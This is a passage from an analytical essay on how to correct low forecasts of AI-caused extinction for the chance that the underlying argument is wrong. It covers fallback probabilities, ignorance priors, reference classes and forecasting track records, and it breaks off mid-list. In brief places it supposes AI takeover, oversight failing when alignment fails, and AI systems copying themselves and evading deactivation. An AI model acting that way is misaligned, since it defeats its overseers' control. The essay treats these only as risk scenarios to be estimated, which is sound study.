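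In the 2010 essay *Confidence Levels Inside and Outside an Argument*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines an election model that gives the incumbent a better than 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. That figure is the confidence *inside* the argument. Someone who knows nothing else about the election should be much less sure, since election models are wrong far more often than one time in a billion. That lower level of confidence is the confidence *outside* the argument, and it corresponds to the all-things-considered probability.

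Some tiny probabilities are not overconfident. Ord and colleagues themselves repeat the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody could run a lottery if people couldn't correctly predict probabilities below one in a million. The argument for a lottery's odds is very short, and organizers can check it against the results of many draws. Similarly, a person with a calculator could say which of the first thousand odd numbers are prime and expect to make at most one mistake, but could not judge a thousand disputed criminal trials that reliably.

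An extreme probability needs support from the track record of similar judgments. Arguments about AI catastrophe are much longer than the argument for a lottery's odds, and they have no track record because the catastrophe has never happened. The closest available record is of forecasts about AI progress.

### How forecasts of AI progress turned out

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 included short-term questions as well as questions about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. Four of them were about AI performance. Three of these were about benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was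 about when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

| Outcome that occurred | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. About one in ten events with a 10% probability should happen, so a single such event doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' figures would give the combination a probability of about 1 in 32,000. But the same general advances in AI improved performance on all four, so the outcomes were not independent, and the result is closer to one big surprise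 than to four separate ones.

Across all the short-term questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, so the experts' better result on AI does not show that they were better forecasters. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which helped their scores only in AI, where progress was fast. On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. For example, the experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50.

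Other forecasts of AI performance have mostly missed in the same direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes contests that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt organized between 2021 and 2023, in which superforecasters underestimated benchmark progress by the widest margin. By the second year machine learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters still guessed too low. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

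The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel had given about a 20% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2030. That forecast is harder to judge because a solution counts only after the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts it, at least two years after publication, as Dan Mayland explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Some of the low probabilities may have reflected that rule instead of doubts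 about AI.

Some forecasters have also overestimated AI progress. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* checks the group's own scenario of very rapid progress. The scenario had AI scoring 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, but the best actual score was 74.5%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found a mixed record among 421 people, most of whom expected AI to outmatch human workers within about 15 years. Their median forecasts were almost exact on two of five benchmarks, too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on the other two. They also expected the combined annualized revenue of three AI companies to reach $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion.

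### From capability errors to catastrophe forecasts

These results are only indirect evidence about forecasts of catastrophe, because such forecasts depend only partly on what AI can do. In the three-step example, the forecaster gave an 80% chance that AI outperforms human professionals before 2100. If that were certain, the overall estimate would rise only from 0.4% to 0.5%. Similarly, the sceptics and the concerned group in the 2023 study disagreed mostly about what capable AI would do, rather than whether it would arrive.

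Faster progress could still affect the other steps. It leaves less time to develop safeguards, which might raise the 5% chance of losing control. The institute's expert panel gave a much higher probability of catastrophe under rapid progress. But AI that improves quickly might also help with safety research, and the benchmark record is not enough to determine which effect is larger.

In the best direct test so far, the Forecasting Research Institute compared 2022 tournament participants' accuracy on short-term questions with their estimates of long-term risks. All the correlations were close to zero, so people who had forecast the near term well were about as worried about extinction as the others. Accuracy on past events also cannot show whether a 0.4% estimate for 2100 is right.

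A few of the forecasts that Epoch AI examined bear more directly on catastrophic risk. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high" during 2025, and it did. Many forecasters had doubted that AI would give non-experts meaningful help in creating such threats. That was a mistake about one route to catastrophe, though a dangerous capability may never lead to any deaths.

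The evidence makes a failure probability of 0.1% hard to defend for an argument about AI catastrophe, though it may suit a short argument in a mature science. A range of 10% to 50% is more plausible. This range is a judgment based on how untested the theories are and how badly good forecasters have misread recent AI progress. No study has measured the failure rate. If the probability of catastrophe is 5% when the argument fails, the forecaster's 0.4% becomes 0.86% at the bottom of the range and 2.7% at the top.

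### Independent arguments and shared assumptions

Additional independent arguments for an estimate can reduce the chance that all the arguments for it fail. Suppose two arguments support the 0.4% estimate and each has a 20% chance of failing. If their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, and the corrected probability falls from 1.32% with one argument to 0.58% with two. With a third independent and equally reliable argument, the chance that all three fail would be 0.8%.

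Now suppose that half of each argument's 20% comes from an assumption they share, such as that AI developers will notice dangerous behaviour before releasing a system. There is a 10% chance that this assumption is false, in which case both arguments fail together. If it is true, each still has an 11.1% chance of failing for its own reasons, which keeps its total at 20%. The chance that both fail is

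0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111² ≈ 11.1%,

almost three times the figure for independent arguments. The corrected probability is then 0.91%. A third argument with the same assumption reduces the chance of joint failure only to 10.1%, and no number of further ones could bring it below 10%.

The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider was stronger because its arguments drew on different evidence, including theories of black holes and the observed survival of dense stars. Arguments that AI catastrophe is unlikely often share more of their evidence and assumptions. For example, ten forecasters who have read the same papers and all expect gradual AI progress do not supply ten independent arguments.

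In the 2022 tournament, the median of many forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual forecast, because individual errors partly cancelled out. But averaging cannot remove an error that most people share, and nearly everyone had underestimated AI.

Ord and colleagues recommend other checks, including having separate teams repeat the calculations and having one group look for dangers while another makes an objective assessment. They believe such methods could often reduce the probability of error by several orders of magnitude. That seems too optimistic for AI. Repeating a three-step multiplication removes very little doubt, and critics can find a missing route to catastrophe only if they think of it.

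### Where doubts about doubts can stop

Checks for errors can also contain errors. García-Berthou and Alcaraz criticized the statistics in leading journals, Jeng found a statistical error in their criticism, and *(Errors in statistical tests)3* then criticized some of Jeng's approach and conclusions. A forecaster's estimate of how often arguments fail can be questioned in the same way, and so can each check of that estimate.

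A forecaster can reasonably stop adding layers of doubt when there is no separate evidence for the next one. If 20% of comparable arguments have turned out wrong, that figure already includes failures from every cause, including misplaced confidence in earlier checks. Subtracting more for "doubt about the doubt" would count some of those failures twice. The arguments may not be comparable, so a forecaster can try several plausible comparison groups and report the range of results.

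Another reason to stop is that further layers often change little. In the earlier example of an endless series, the first layer of doubt raised the chance of failure from 10% to 13%, and all the later layers added only 1.3 percentage points. The fallback probability usually deserves more attention. With a 30% chance of failure, lowering the fallback from 5% to 1% reduces the forecaster's estimate from 1.78% to 0.58%.

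## Choosing a probability when the argument is set aside

The fallback probability is the hardest number to set in the correction. A forecaster can compare an argument's chance of failing with error rates in other fields, but nobody has a record of how often catastrophe followed when an argument about AI turned out to be flawed. The 5% in the earlier examples was an assumption, and other assumptions that look reasonable at first give anything from under 1% to over 90%.

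### Splitting belief evenly

One approach is to proceed as if there were no relevant evidence. Under the *principle of indifference*, as stated in Norton's *Ignorance and Indifference* (2008), someone who has no grounds for preferring one of several outcomes to the others should believe each equally. For a die, this gives each face a probability of one in six. A probability that comes from such a rule is called an *ignorance prior*.

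The rule needs a *partition*, a list of mutually exclusive outcomes that cover every possibility. It does not specify which partition to use, and different partitions can give different probabilities. The last column below shows the result of combining each ignorance prior with the forecaster's 0.4% estimate, assuming a 10% chance that the argument fails.

| Division of the possibilities | Ignorance prior for catastrophe | Corrected estimate |
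|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe or no catastrophe | 50% | 5.4% |
| 100 possible futures, one of them catastrophic | 1% | 0.46% |
| Four safeguards that must all fail, each at even odds | 0.5⁴ = 6.25% | 0.99% |
| Four dangers, any one of which is enough, each at even odds | 1 − 0.5⁴ = 93.75% | 9.7% |

This is *partition dependence*. Always using the most detailed list does not solve the problem, because most lists can be made more detailed. Norton repeats an example from the economist John Maynard Keynes, about a man who comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain. Indifference gives France a probability of one in three. If the list has only France and the British Isles, France gets one in two, and if the list splits Ireland into counties, France gets far less.

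The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's cube factory example shows that the problem remains even when everyone agrees on the range of possibilities. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to 1 metre, and nothing else is known about them. What is the probability that the next cube has a side of half a metre or less?

- Sides run from 0 to 1 metre, and half a metre is halfway, so the probability is 1/2.
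- Faces have areas from 0 to 1 square metre. A half-metre side gives a face of 0.25 square metres, so the probability is 1/4.
- Volumes run from 0 to 1 cubic metre. A half-metre side gives a volume of 0.125 cubic metres, so the probability is 1/8.

Norton uses an older puzzle about a glass of wine and water to show that treating length as the natural quantity, from which area and volume follow, does not solve the general problem. The ratio of water to wine in the glass lies between 1/2 and 2. If every value of that ratio is equally likely, there is a 2/3 chance that the glass holds more water than wine. But the ratio of wine to water also lies between 1/2 and 2, and spreading belief evenly over that ratio gives a 1/3 chance. Neither ratio is more natural than the other. Spreading belief evenly over the logarithm of the ratio treats both alike and gives 1/2, but Norton points out that other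 problems have several competing symmetries, each of which calls for a different distribution.

The same difficulty affects the choice of a fallback. Suppose the forecaster is sure only that the fallback probability lies between 0.01% and 10%. Treating every value in that range as equally likely gives an average of 5%. The forecaster could instead treat each factor of ten as equally likely, placing a third of the belief between 0.01% and 0.1%, a third between 0.1% and 1%, and a third between 1% and 10%. The average is then 1.4%. The corrected estimate is 0.86% with the first average and 0.50% with the second.

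### How wording moves people's estimates

People who estimate probabilities seem to use ignorance priors without noticing. The psychologists Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich demonstrated this in 2003 by asking the same question in two ways. One group estimated the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the following week, which suggests two outcomes and a default of 50%. Another group estimated the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven outcomes and a default of 14%. Across three such questions, 49% of the answers to the many-outcome wording matched its default, and 19% of the answers to the two-outcome wording matched that same figure. The effect remained when participants had some relevant knowledge. After reading part of a recommendation letter, they gave the candidate a median 40% chance of a job offer under one wording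 and 23% under the other.

The original groups were small, with 94 people answering the first set of questions. Ding and Feldman repeated four of the studies with 603 Americans in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* (2025).

| Question | Defaults suggested by the two wordings | Average answer, two-outcome wording | Average answer, many-outcome wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hottest day | 50% and 14% | 31.9% | 26.7% |
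| Sports | 50% and 14% | 27.7% | 25.1% |
| Business | 50% and 3% | 19.8% | 18.0% |
| Second weather question | 50% and 71% | 56.8% | 66.9% |
| Job offer | 50% and 10% | 59.9% | 47.5% |

The effect was clear for the two weather questions and the job offer, doubtful for sports and absent for business, and it was mostly smaller than in the original study. The wording did not reliably change behaviour. In 2003, 23% of participants took a risky bet when the wording suggested two outcomes, compared with 11% when it suggested many. In the new study, the shares were 21% and 24%.

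Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, model an expert's answer as a weighted average of the expert's underlying probability, the equal split and the answers to earlier questions. If the earlier answers are left out, Ding and Feldman's averages imply a weight on the equal split of about 15% for the hottest-day question and 31% for the job-offer question. With a 15% weight, a person whose underlying probability of catastrophe was 1% would answer 8.4% to a yes-or-no question, where the equal split is 50%, but 1% if asked about one outcome among 100, where the equal split is also 1%.

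Careful forecasters cannot be this suggestible when they estimate the probability of extinction. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a median of 0.38%. If an answer that low includes any pull toward 50%, the weight on the 50% is below 1%. Fallback estimates are more exposed to this pull because the person making one has just discarded the main reason for giving a particular number. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* attributes partition dependence to a prior that treats all the suggested outcomes alike, and it predicts a stronger pull when people know less.

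Expertise reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it. In five studies described in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Fox and Robert Clemen found less partition dependence among people who knew more about the subject. But leading experts in decision analysis, whose work includes eliciting probabilities from other people, were still susceptible. In *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, people who gave a lower and an upper probability instead of a single probability also showed the bias.

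Checking whether the probabilities that an event will and will not happen add up to 100% is a common test of consistency, but it would not detect this effect of wording. Ding and Feldman asked participants for the two probabilities separately for each event. With one exception, the average answers added up to about 100%, even where the wording had shifted them.

### Counting past cases

Instead of splitting belief evenly, a forecaster can look for a *reference class*, a set of past cases similar enough to serve as a guide. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander offers two for AI. The first is the roughly 100 major inventions since the start of agriculture, none of which has killed everyone. The second is the roughly one dozen times a human-like species gave rise to a more intelligent one, which by Alexander's account wiped out its predecessor each time.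 These classes suggest base rates of about 0% and 100%.

A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace turns such records into less extreme probabilities. If an event has happened *s* times in *n* cases, the probability that it happens in the next case is

(*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2).

For the inventions this is 1/102, or about 1%. For the successor species it is 13/14, or about 93%.

Laplace's rule follows from treating every long-run frequency, from never to always, as equally likely before seeing any cases. It therefore depends on the principle of indifference, and with no cases it gives 50%. A version for ten possible outcomes replaces the 2 with a 10. That barely changes the result for inventions, which becomes 0.9%, but it lowers the result for successor species to 59%, because a dozen cases are too few to outweigh the prior.

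The gap between 1% and 93% comes almost entirely from the choice of reference class. The same formula produced both numbers, and more careful counting would not bring them together. Choosing between them requires deciding whether advanced AI is more like a tool or a rival species, which was the original disagreement. Alexander makes the same point and adds that readers of the forum LessWrong call the exchange "reference class tennis".

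Each record also has its own faults. The record of inventions could not include one that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to count it. Tegmark and Bostrom noticed the same gap in the safety argument for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. A narrower class, such as inventions able to pursue goals without human direction, might contain no past cases and give a probability of 50%. In the record of species, some predecessors probably evolved into their successors instead of dying out in competition with them, and none designed its successor.

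A forecaster who finds both comparisons partly relevant could take a weighted average of their probabilities. With 90% of the weight on inventions and 10% on successor species, the result is about 10%. With 99% and 1%, it is 1.9%, so even a 1% weight on successor species nearly doubles the estimate from inventions alone. The weights depend on the forecaster's judgment of what AI is like and can't be derived by counting past cases.

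*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* rejects reference classes for this question. It argues that animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths don't help us judge whether superintelligent AI is possible or whether people would lose control of it. It accepts that no reference class is ever uniquely correct, but argues that the choice matters more for some questions than others. Choosing different past data might change an estimate of car accidents by 20%, which is good enough for an insurer. In Alexander's pair, the choice changes the estimate by a factor of 95. This is a strong reason not to rely on either class alone, but a weaker reason to ignore both, because a forecaster who ignores them still needs a fallback probability.

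### Is 50% the right answer for total uncertainty?

Alexander was replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had called existential risk from AI a distant possibility like every other imaginable future. Alexander reads this as possibly an argument from counting, in which extinction has a 1% probability if it is one of 100 things that could happen. This wrongly assumes that all the scenarios are equally specific and equally likely. Alexander illustrates the problem with an alien starship 100 miles long approaching Earth. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders in need of uranium, or the ship might be an empty husk. By the counting method, listing enough such scenarios lowers the chance that the aliens kill everyone to 1%, and a more inventive author could get it below 0.5%.

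Yet the same essay recommends 50% for any statement a person is totally uncertain about, such as "bloxors are greeblic". This looks inconsistent, since 50% also comes from counting possibilities, in this case two, true and false.

The advice to assign 50% is defensible for a nonsense statement, because there is no reason to favour "bloxors are greeblic" over its denial. It fails once the person knows how several statements are related. Suppose the person learns that *greeblic* and two other unfamiliar words name different colours, and that a bloxor can have only one colour. Assigning 50% to each of the three colours would then total 150%, which is impossible.

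Anyone who understands the statement "AI causes human extinction" knows that it describes one specific outcome among many, and that a technology more capable than people would be unlike earlier inventions. That knowledge rules out total uncertainty, so 50% is no more of a default here than 1%. Alexander himself gives 33%, after long thought about the question. Astral Codex Ten is consistent if the 50% applies only to nonsense statements like the one about bloxors. If the 50% is also meant to apply to AI until someone argues for another number, it repeats the mistake of counting scenarios, only with fewer of them.

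### Safeguards that depend on one another

*What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) shows that indifference still causes problems when the partition is a list of safeguards. Such a list looks better than a list of futures because each item describes something that could prevent the catastrophe. Grossi examines a model by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne that has four safeguards. Technical barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, humanity might ban the research, the AI's goals might be harmless (*alignment*), or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems (*oversight*). If each has a 50% chance of working when the ones before it have failed, the chance that all four fail is 6.25%.

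Grossi argues that this is too low, because oversight of extremely powerful AI would probably rely on other AI. Methods of that kind work only if those other systems have harmless goals, so they fail whenever alignment fails. If half of oversight's 50% comes from such methods, only 25% remains once alignment has failed, and the chance of catastrophe is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 ≈ 9.4%.

That is one and a half times the original figure, although Grossi describes the increase as roughly a third. Grossi then adds that a ban on research is a crude form of oversight. If the 50% is split equally among methods that need alignment, methods that need a ban and methods that need neither, only a third of it remains when alignment and the ban both fail, and the chance of catastrophe becomes 10.4%.

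These numbers are not quite consistent. Grossi also assumes that harmless AI would always provide oversight, so if AI has a 50% chance of being harmless, oversight through harmless AI has a 50% chance too, not 25%. If the total chance of oversight stayed at 50%, the other methods would add nothing to it, and the chance of catastrophe would be 12.5%. Giving the other methods a separate 50% chance would bring it back to 6.25%.

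Grossi's general point holds for anyone who chose 50% as the overall chance that oversight works. But the original model uses the chance that oversight works *given* that the other safeguards have failed. A forecaster who chose 50% with that condition in mind has already allowed for the links between safeguards and has nothing to correct.

Indifference can also push the estimate down. Grossi calls not knowing all the relevant possibilities *state-space uncertainty*. One common way to allow for it is to add a catch-all safeguard that covers anything missing from the list. If the catch-all has even odds of failing, the estimate falls from 6.25% to 3.125%. If it turned out to contain four separate safeguards, each with even odds of failing, the estimate would be 0.39%. Nobody knows how many unlisted safeguards there are, or how they would affect one another. Grossi concludes that, without an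 assumption about the catch-all, the probability of catastrophe probably has no defensible value or range.

A forecaster who adds a catch-all for unlisted safeguards but not for unlisted dangers biases the probability of catastrophe downward, because unlisted dangers would raise it.

*Option uncertainty* is uncertainty about what an action would lead to. Grossi describes an AI accident that frightens governments into trying to ban further research. Funding dries up, but powerful AI arrives anyway, mainly because AI systems improve themselves, and the methods for overseeing it are out of date. The failed ban has made oversight less likely to work. The simple model leaves out this effect because it assumes that a safeguard either saves humanity or leaves the later safeguards unchanged. A fallback built from safeguards should therefore give oversight a lower chance of working after a failed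 ban than if nobody had attempted one.

### Norton's objection and the Bayesian reply

Norton thinks the paradoxes all come from treating complete ignorance as a probability distribution, and that the principle of indifference itself is sound. In his view, a completely ignorant person should have the same degree of belief in every outcome, or combination of outcomes, that is neither certain nor impossible. Someone who knew nothing about AI would be equally confident of "catastrophe", "stagnation" and "catastrophe or stagnation". But if catastrophe and stagnation exclude each other, the probability of "catastrophe or stagnation" is the sum of the other two, so all three can be equal only if they are all zero.

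Zero does not represent ignorance either. The probabilities in a complete partition must add up to one, so they cannot all be zero, and no later evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero. Norton holds that equal probabilities are justified only when a person knows enough to identify the right partition. In *Problems for Probability*, he explains that a die's physical symmetry provides that knowledge. Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, similarly calls it a cognitive achievement to become able to treat a claim as a matter of known risk, and indifference principles make that achievement look trivial.

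*Bayesians*, who represent degrees of belief as probabilities and revise them as evidence comes in, can reply that people have to act. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* quotes the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who holds that all uncertainty must end up as a probability because a decision requires one. Suppose a government that cares only about expected cost refuses to spend $1 billion on a measure that would certainly prevent a possible $1 trillion disaster. It is acting as though the disaster had a probability below 0.1%, even if no one has estimated that probability.

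Coverage Critic answers that people can make decisions without probabilistic decision theory and need not express their ignorance as a probability distribution. This answer is fair but limited. The government's refusal reveals what probability it is acting on, though it may have no evidence for that probability.

A better reply is that nobody who needs a fallback is completely ignorant, because only one argument has failed. A forecaster who finds a mistake in the three-step calculation still knows what other researchers think, that companies are competing to build more capable AI, and that governments have regulated dangerous technologies before. Norton's objection defeats the claim that 50% or 1% expresses a lack of knowledge. It is much weaker against a fallback based on the remaining knowledge, even though that knowledge doesn't determine a single number.

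### Building a fallback in practice

A forecaster can begin by partitioning the possibilities by mechanism, that is, by what would have to happen for a catastrophe to occur or fail to occur. No such partition is uniquely correct, but evidence can bear on each part separately, whereas no evidence could show that there are 100 possible futures rather than 200. The forecaster then uses even odds only until there is evidence to replace them.

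In the four-safeguard model, for example, the forecaster might replace the 50% chance that technical barriers fail with the expert panel's median of 80% for AI that outperforms human professionals before 2100. That figure is probably too high, because outperforming professionals is a lower bar than being "extremely powerful". But it comes from a survey, so a flaw in the forecaster's own argument would not undermine it. The fallback probability becomes 0.8 × 0.5³ = 10%.

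The forecaster should then vary the partition. If oversight has only a 25% chance of working once alignment has failed, as in Grossi's two-way split, the fallback rises from 10% to 15%. Adding a catch-all safeguard with a 50% chance of working instead lowers it from 10% to 5%. A more optimistic forecaster, who thinks that a ban, alignment and oversight would each have an 80% chance of working after the others had failed, gets 0.8 × 0.2³ = 0.64%.

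| Assumptions | Fallback probability | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Even odds for a ban, alignment and oversight | 10% | 1.4% |
| Same, with oversight at 25% | 15% | 1.9% |
| Even odds, with a catch-all safeguard | 5% | 0.86% |
| 80% for a ban, alignment and oversight | 0.64% | 0.42% |

Reporting this range, with the assumption behind each figure, is more informative than reporting an average because the table shows what people would have to agree on to agree about the fallback probability. Most of the spread comes from different assumptions about how well the safeguards would work, and evidence about AI systems and institutions can inform those assumptions. Someone could still defend assumptions that give a probability outside this range.

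A forecaster who relies on other people's figures should ask some people for the probability of catastrophe and others for the probabilities of several listed outcomes. Each person should answer only one version because, in the model from Prava and colleagues, a person's earlier answers pull later ones toward them, which would hide the effect of the wording.

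## Checking forecasts of AI catastrophe below one percent

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a median of 0.38% for human extinction caused by AI by 2100. Someone might treat that figure as a model output, give it a 20% chance of failing, and fall back on the AI experts' median of 3% if it does. The corrected probability is then

0.8 × 0.38% + 0.2 × 3% ≈ 0.9%.

The 3% fallback has some outside support. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the mean forecast on the prediction site Metaculus in March 2026 was a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points. But a more sceptical person might choose a fallback of 0.1%, and the same doubt would then lower the forecast slightly, to about 0.32%.

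| Chance of failure | Fallback of 0.1% | Fallback of 1% | Fallback of 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.37% | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| 20% | 0.32% | 0.50% | 0.90% |
| 50% | 0.24% | 0.69% | 1.69% |

None of these results comes close to 1 in 1,000. Even with a fallback of zero, the chance of failure would have to reach 74% to bring 0.38% down to 1 in 1,000. Anyone who believes a much smaller number therefore needs a different argument that produces a much smaller estimate.

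### What would justify a smaller number

The argument-flaw floor is the chance that the argument behind a forecast fails, multiplied by the fallback, which is the probability of catastrophe if it does. The forecast cannot be lower than this product, so for a given forecast, each chance of failure sets a maximum for the fallback. A lower forecast therefore requires more confidence that the argument is sound or that catastrophe is unlikely even if it fails.

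| Forecast | Highest fallback at a 1% chance of failure | At 10% | At 20% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 500,000 |

A forecast of 1 in 1,000 is fairly easy to defend. If the argument behind it has a 20% chance of failing, the fallback (the probability of extinction the forecaster would give without the argument) can be as high as 0.5%, which is above the superforecasters' own estimate. A forecast of one in a million is much harder to defend. With the same 20% chance of failure, the fallback would have to be below 1 in 200,000, so nearly all of the forecaster's confidence would have to come from something other than the argument. With a 3% fallback, the argument could have no more than about a 1 in 30,000 chance of failing.

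Freitas-Groff (2023) compared superhuman AI with several reference classes and estimated priors for AI-caused extinction by 2070 ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Even if the probability of extinction when the argument fails is only 1 in 10,000, a forecast of one in a million requires an argument with at most a 1% chance of failing, but a 10% to 50% chance seems plausible for arguments about AI.

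A small forecast can also conflict with the forecaster's other beliefs. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, imagines someone who puts existential risk from AI at 1 in a million, gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise the risk estimate to 1 in 1,000 if the attack happened. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of moving to 1 in 1,000 implies a current estimate of at least 1 in 100,000, ten times the stated one.

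The sceptics' forecasts in the 2023 study pass the same test. Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, says in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that the sceptics gave about a 1% chance that an independent evaluator would find AI models able to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation by 2030. Such a finding would have raised their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. That possibility therefore contributes 1% of 1%, or 0.01%, which is well below their overall estimate of 0.1%.

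Survey medians can fail this check too. Dickens (2025), in *Is It So Much to Ask*, points out that in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median was 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment from AI advances, but 10% for the same outcome from an inability to control AI, which is only one of the ways it could happen. Another of Dickens's examples is less clear. Forecasts on one Metaculus question put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 0.3%, while a related series implied that the chance of the population falling by more than 95% was either 3.66% or 12.16%, depending on how the site combined the forecasts. A reader replied that most such collapses might leave survivors, in which case the forecasts don't conflict.

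### Has the forecaster already allowed for error?

The correction applies to a model's output. A forecaster's personal judgment may already allow for error, in which case correcting it would count the same doubt twice.

A superforecaster might have an argument that puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1%, but think the argument has a 20% chance of failing and use an estimate of 1.5% if it does. The forecaster then reports 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 1.5% = 0.38%. A reader who doesn't know that the published number already includes this correction, and applies the same 20% and 1.5% to it, gets 0.60%. The second correction raises the estimate by more than half without any new reason for doubt.

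The tournament's 0.38% is probably closer to a judgment than to a model output. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, observe that the participants' written explanations contain no quantitative models, especially of what would happen after someone develops powerful AI. But the same number can also be a model output. *The Economics of p(doom)* reproduces it from four assumed probabilities, one of 20% and three of 10%. The total comes to 0.38% if the 20% and one of the 10% conditions must both hold and either of the other two is then enough:

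0.2 × 0.1 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.38%.

This version makes no allowance for a wrong structure, so someone relying on it should apply the correction.

One reader of AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter that published Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, gave both a calculated probability of an AI takeover and a final estimate adjusted for doubts about the calculation. The reader assigned probabilities of 95%, 65%, 20%, 50% and 15% to five conditions for a takeover, which multiply to about 0.9%. The final estimate was about 1 in 10,000, partly because the worry resembles the beliefs of doomsday cults and partly because detailed long-term predictions have a bad record. Correcting the 1 in 10,000 for those doubts would count them twice. But the size of the adjustment is questionable, because going from 0.9% to 0.01% means nearly discarding the calculation. It requires about a 99% chance that the five-step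 argument fails, and a takeover probability of about 0.01% or less if it does.

A few questions can reveal what kind of number a published forecast is:

- Did the forecaster calculate it from stated inputs and publish the result unchanged?
- Does it include routes to catastrophe that the explanation leaves out?
- What would the forecaster say if the main argument turned out to be wrong, and how much did that answer affect the published number?
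- Would the forecaster use the number for a real decision, or adjust it first?

The forecasters' answers may already include some allowance for error. Forecasters can allow for their own mistakes and still miss one that most of the group shares, as the superforecasters seem to have done with AI progress. A reader can correct for the shared mistake alone. If the 0.38% estimate already accounts for half of the 20% chance of failure, applying a 3% fallback estimate to the remaining 10% gives a total of about 0.64% instead of 0.9%.

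### Can anyone measure skill at such forecasts?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can have a track record on AI that would justify trusting their estimates of extinction risk without these checks. Their objection to reference classes applies to track records too, since success at predicting elections would not make them believe a forecaster who announced without evidence that aliens were about to land. Rare events also provide very little data for building a track record, and forecasts for 2100 take too long to check.

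*Reciprocal scoring* shortens the wait by rewarding people for predicting other people's forecasts. Karger describes an experiment with 1,500 members of the public, in which trying to match superforecasters' forecasts improved accuracy on short-term questions about as much as rewards for matching real outcomes. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the method can work but say it leaves the other two problems unsolved. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the participants in the 2022 tournament who best predicted one another's views gave lower probabilities of extinction. This is only weak evidence for those lower estimates, because predicting what other forecasters think is a different skill from predicting what AI will do.

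Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the difficulty of checking forecasts of rare events with two forecasters, F and G, who predict different sets of events. The true probabilities in both sets are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G reports 1% even for an event with a one in a million chance. They ask how many forecasts each would have to make before F had a 95% chance of the better average score.

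The answer depends on the scoring rule. The *logarithmic score* is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. If an event occurs, a forecast of 99% scores −0.01 and a forecast of 1% scores −4.6. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower Brier scores are better. Both rules are *proper*, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe.

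1. F and G behave differently only when the true probability is below 1%, which is the case for 1% of events.
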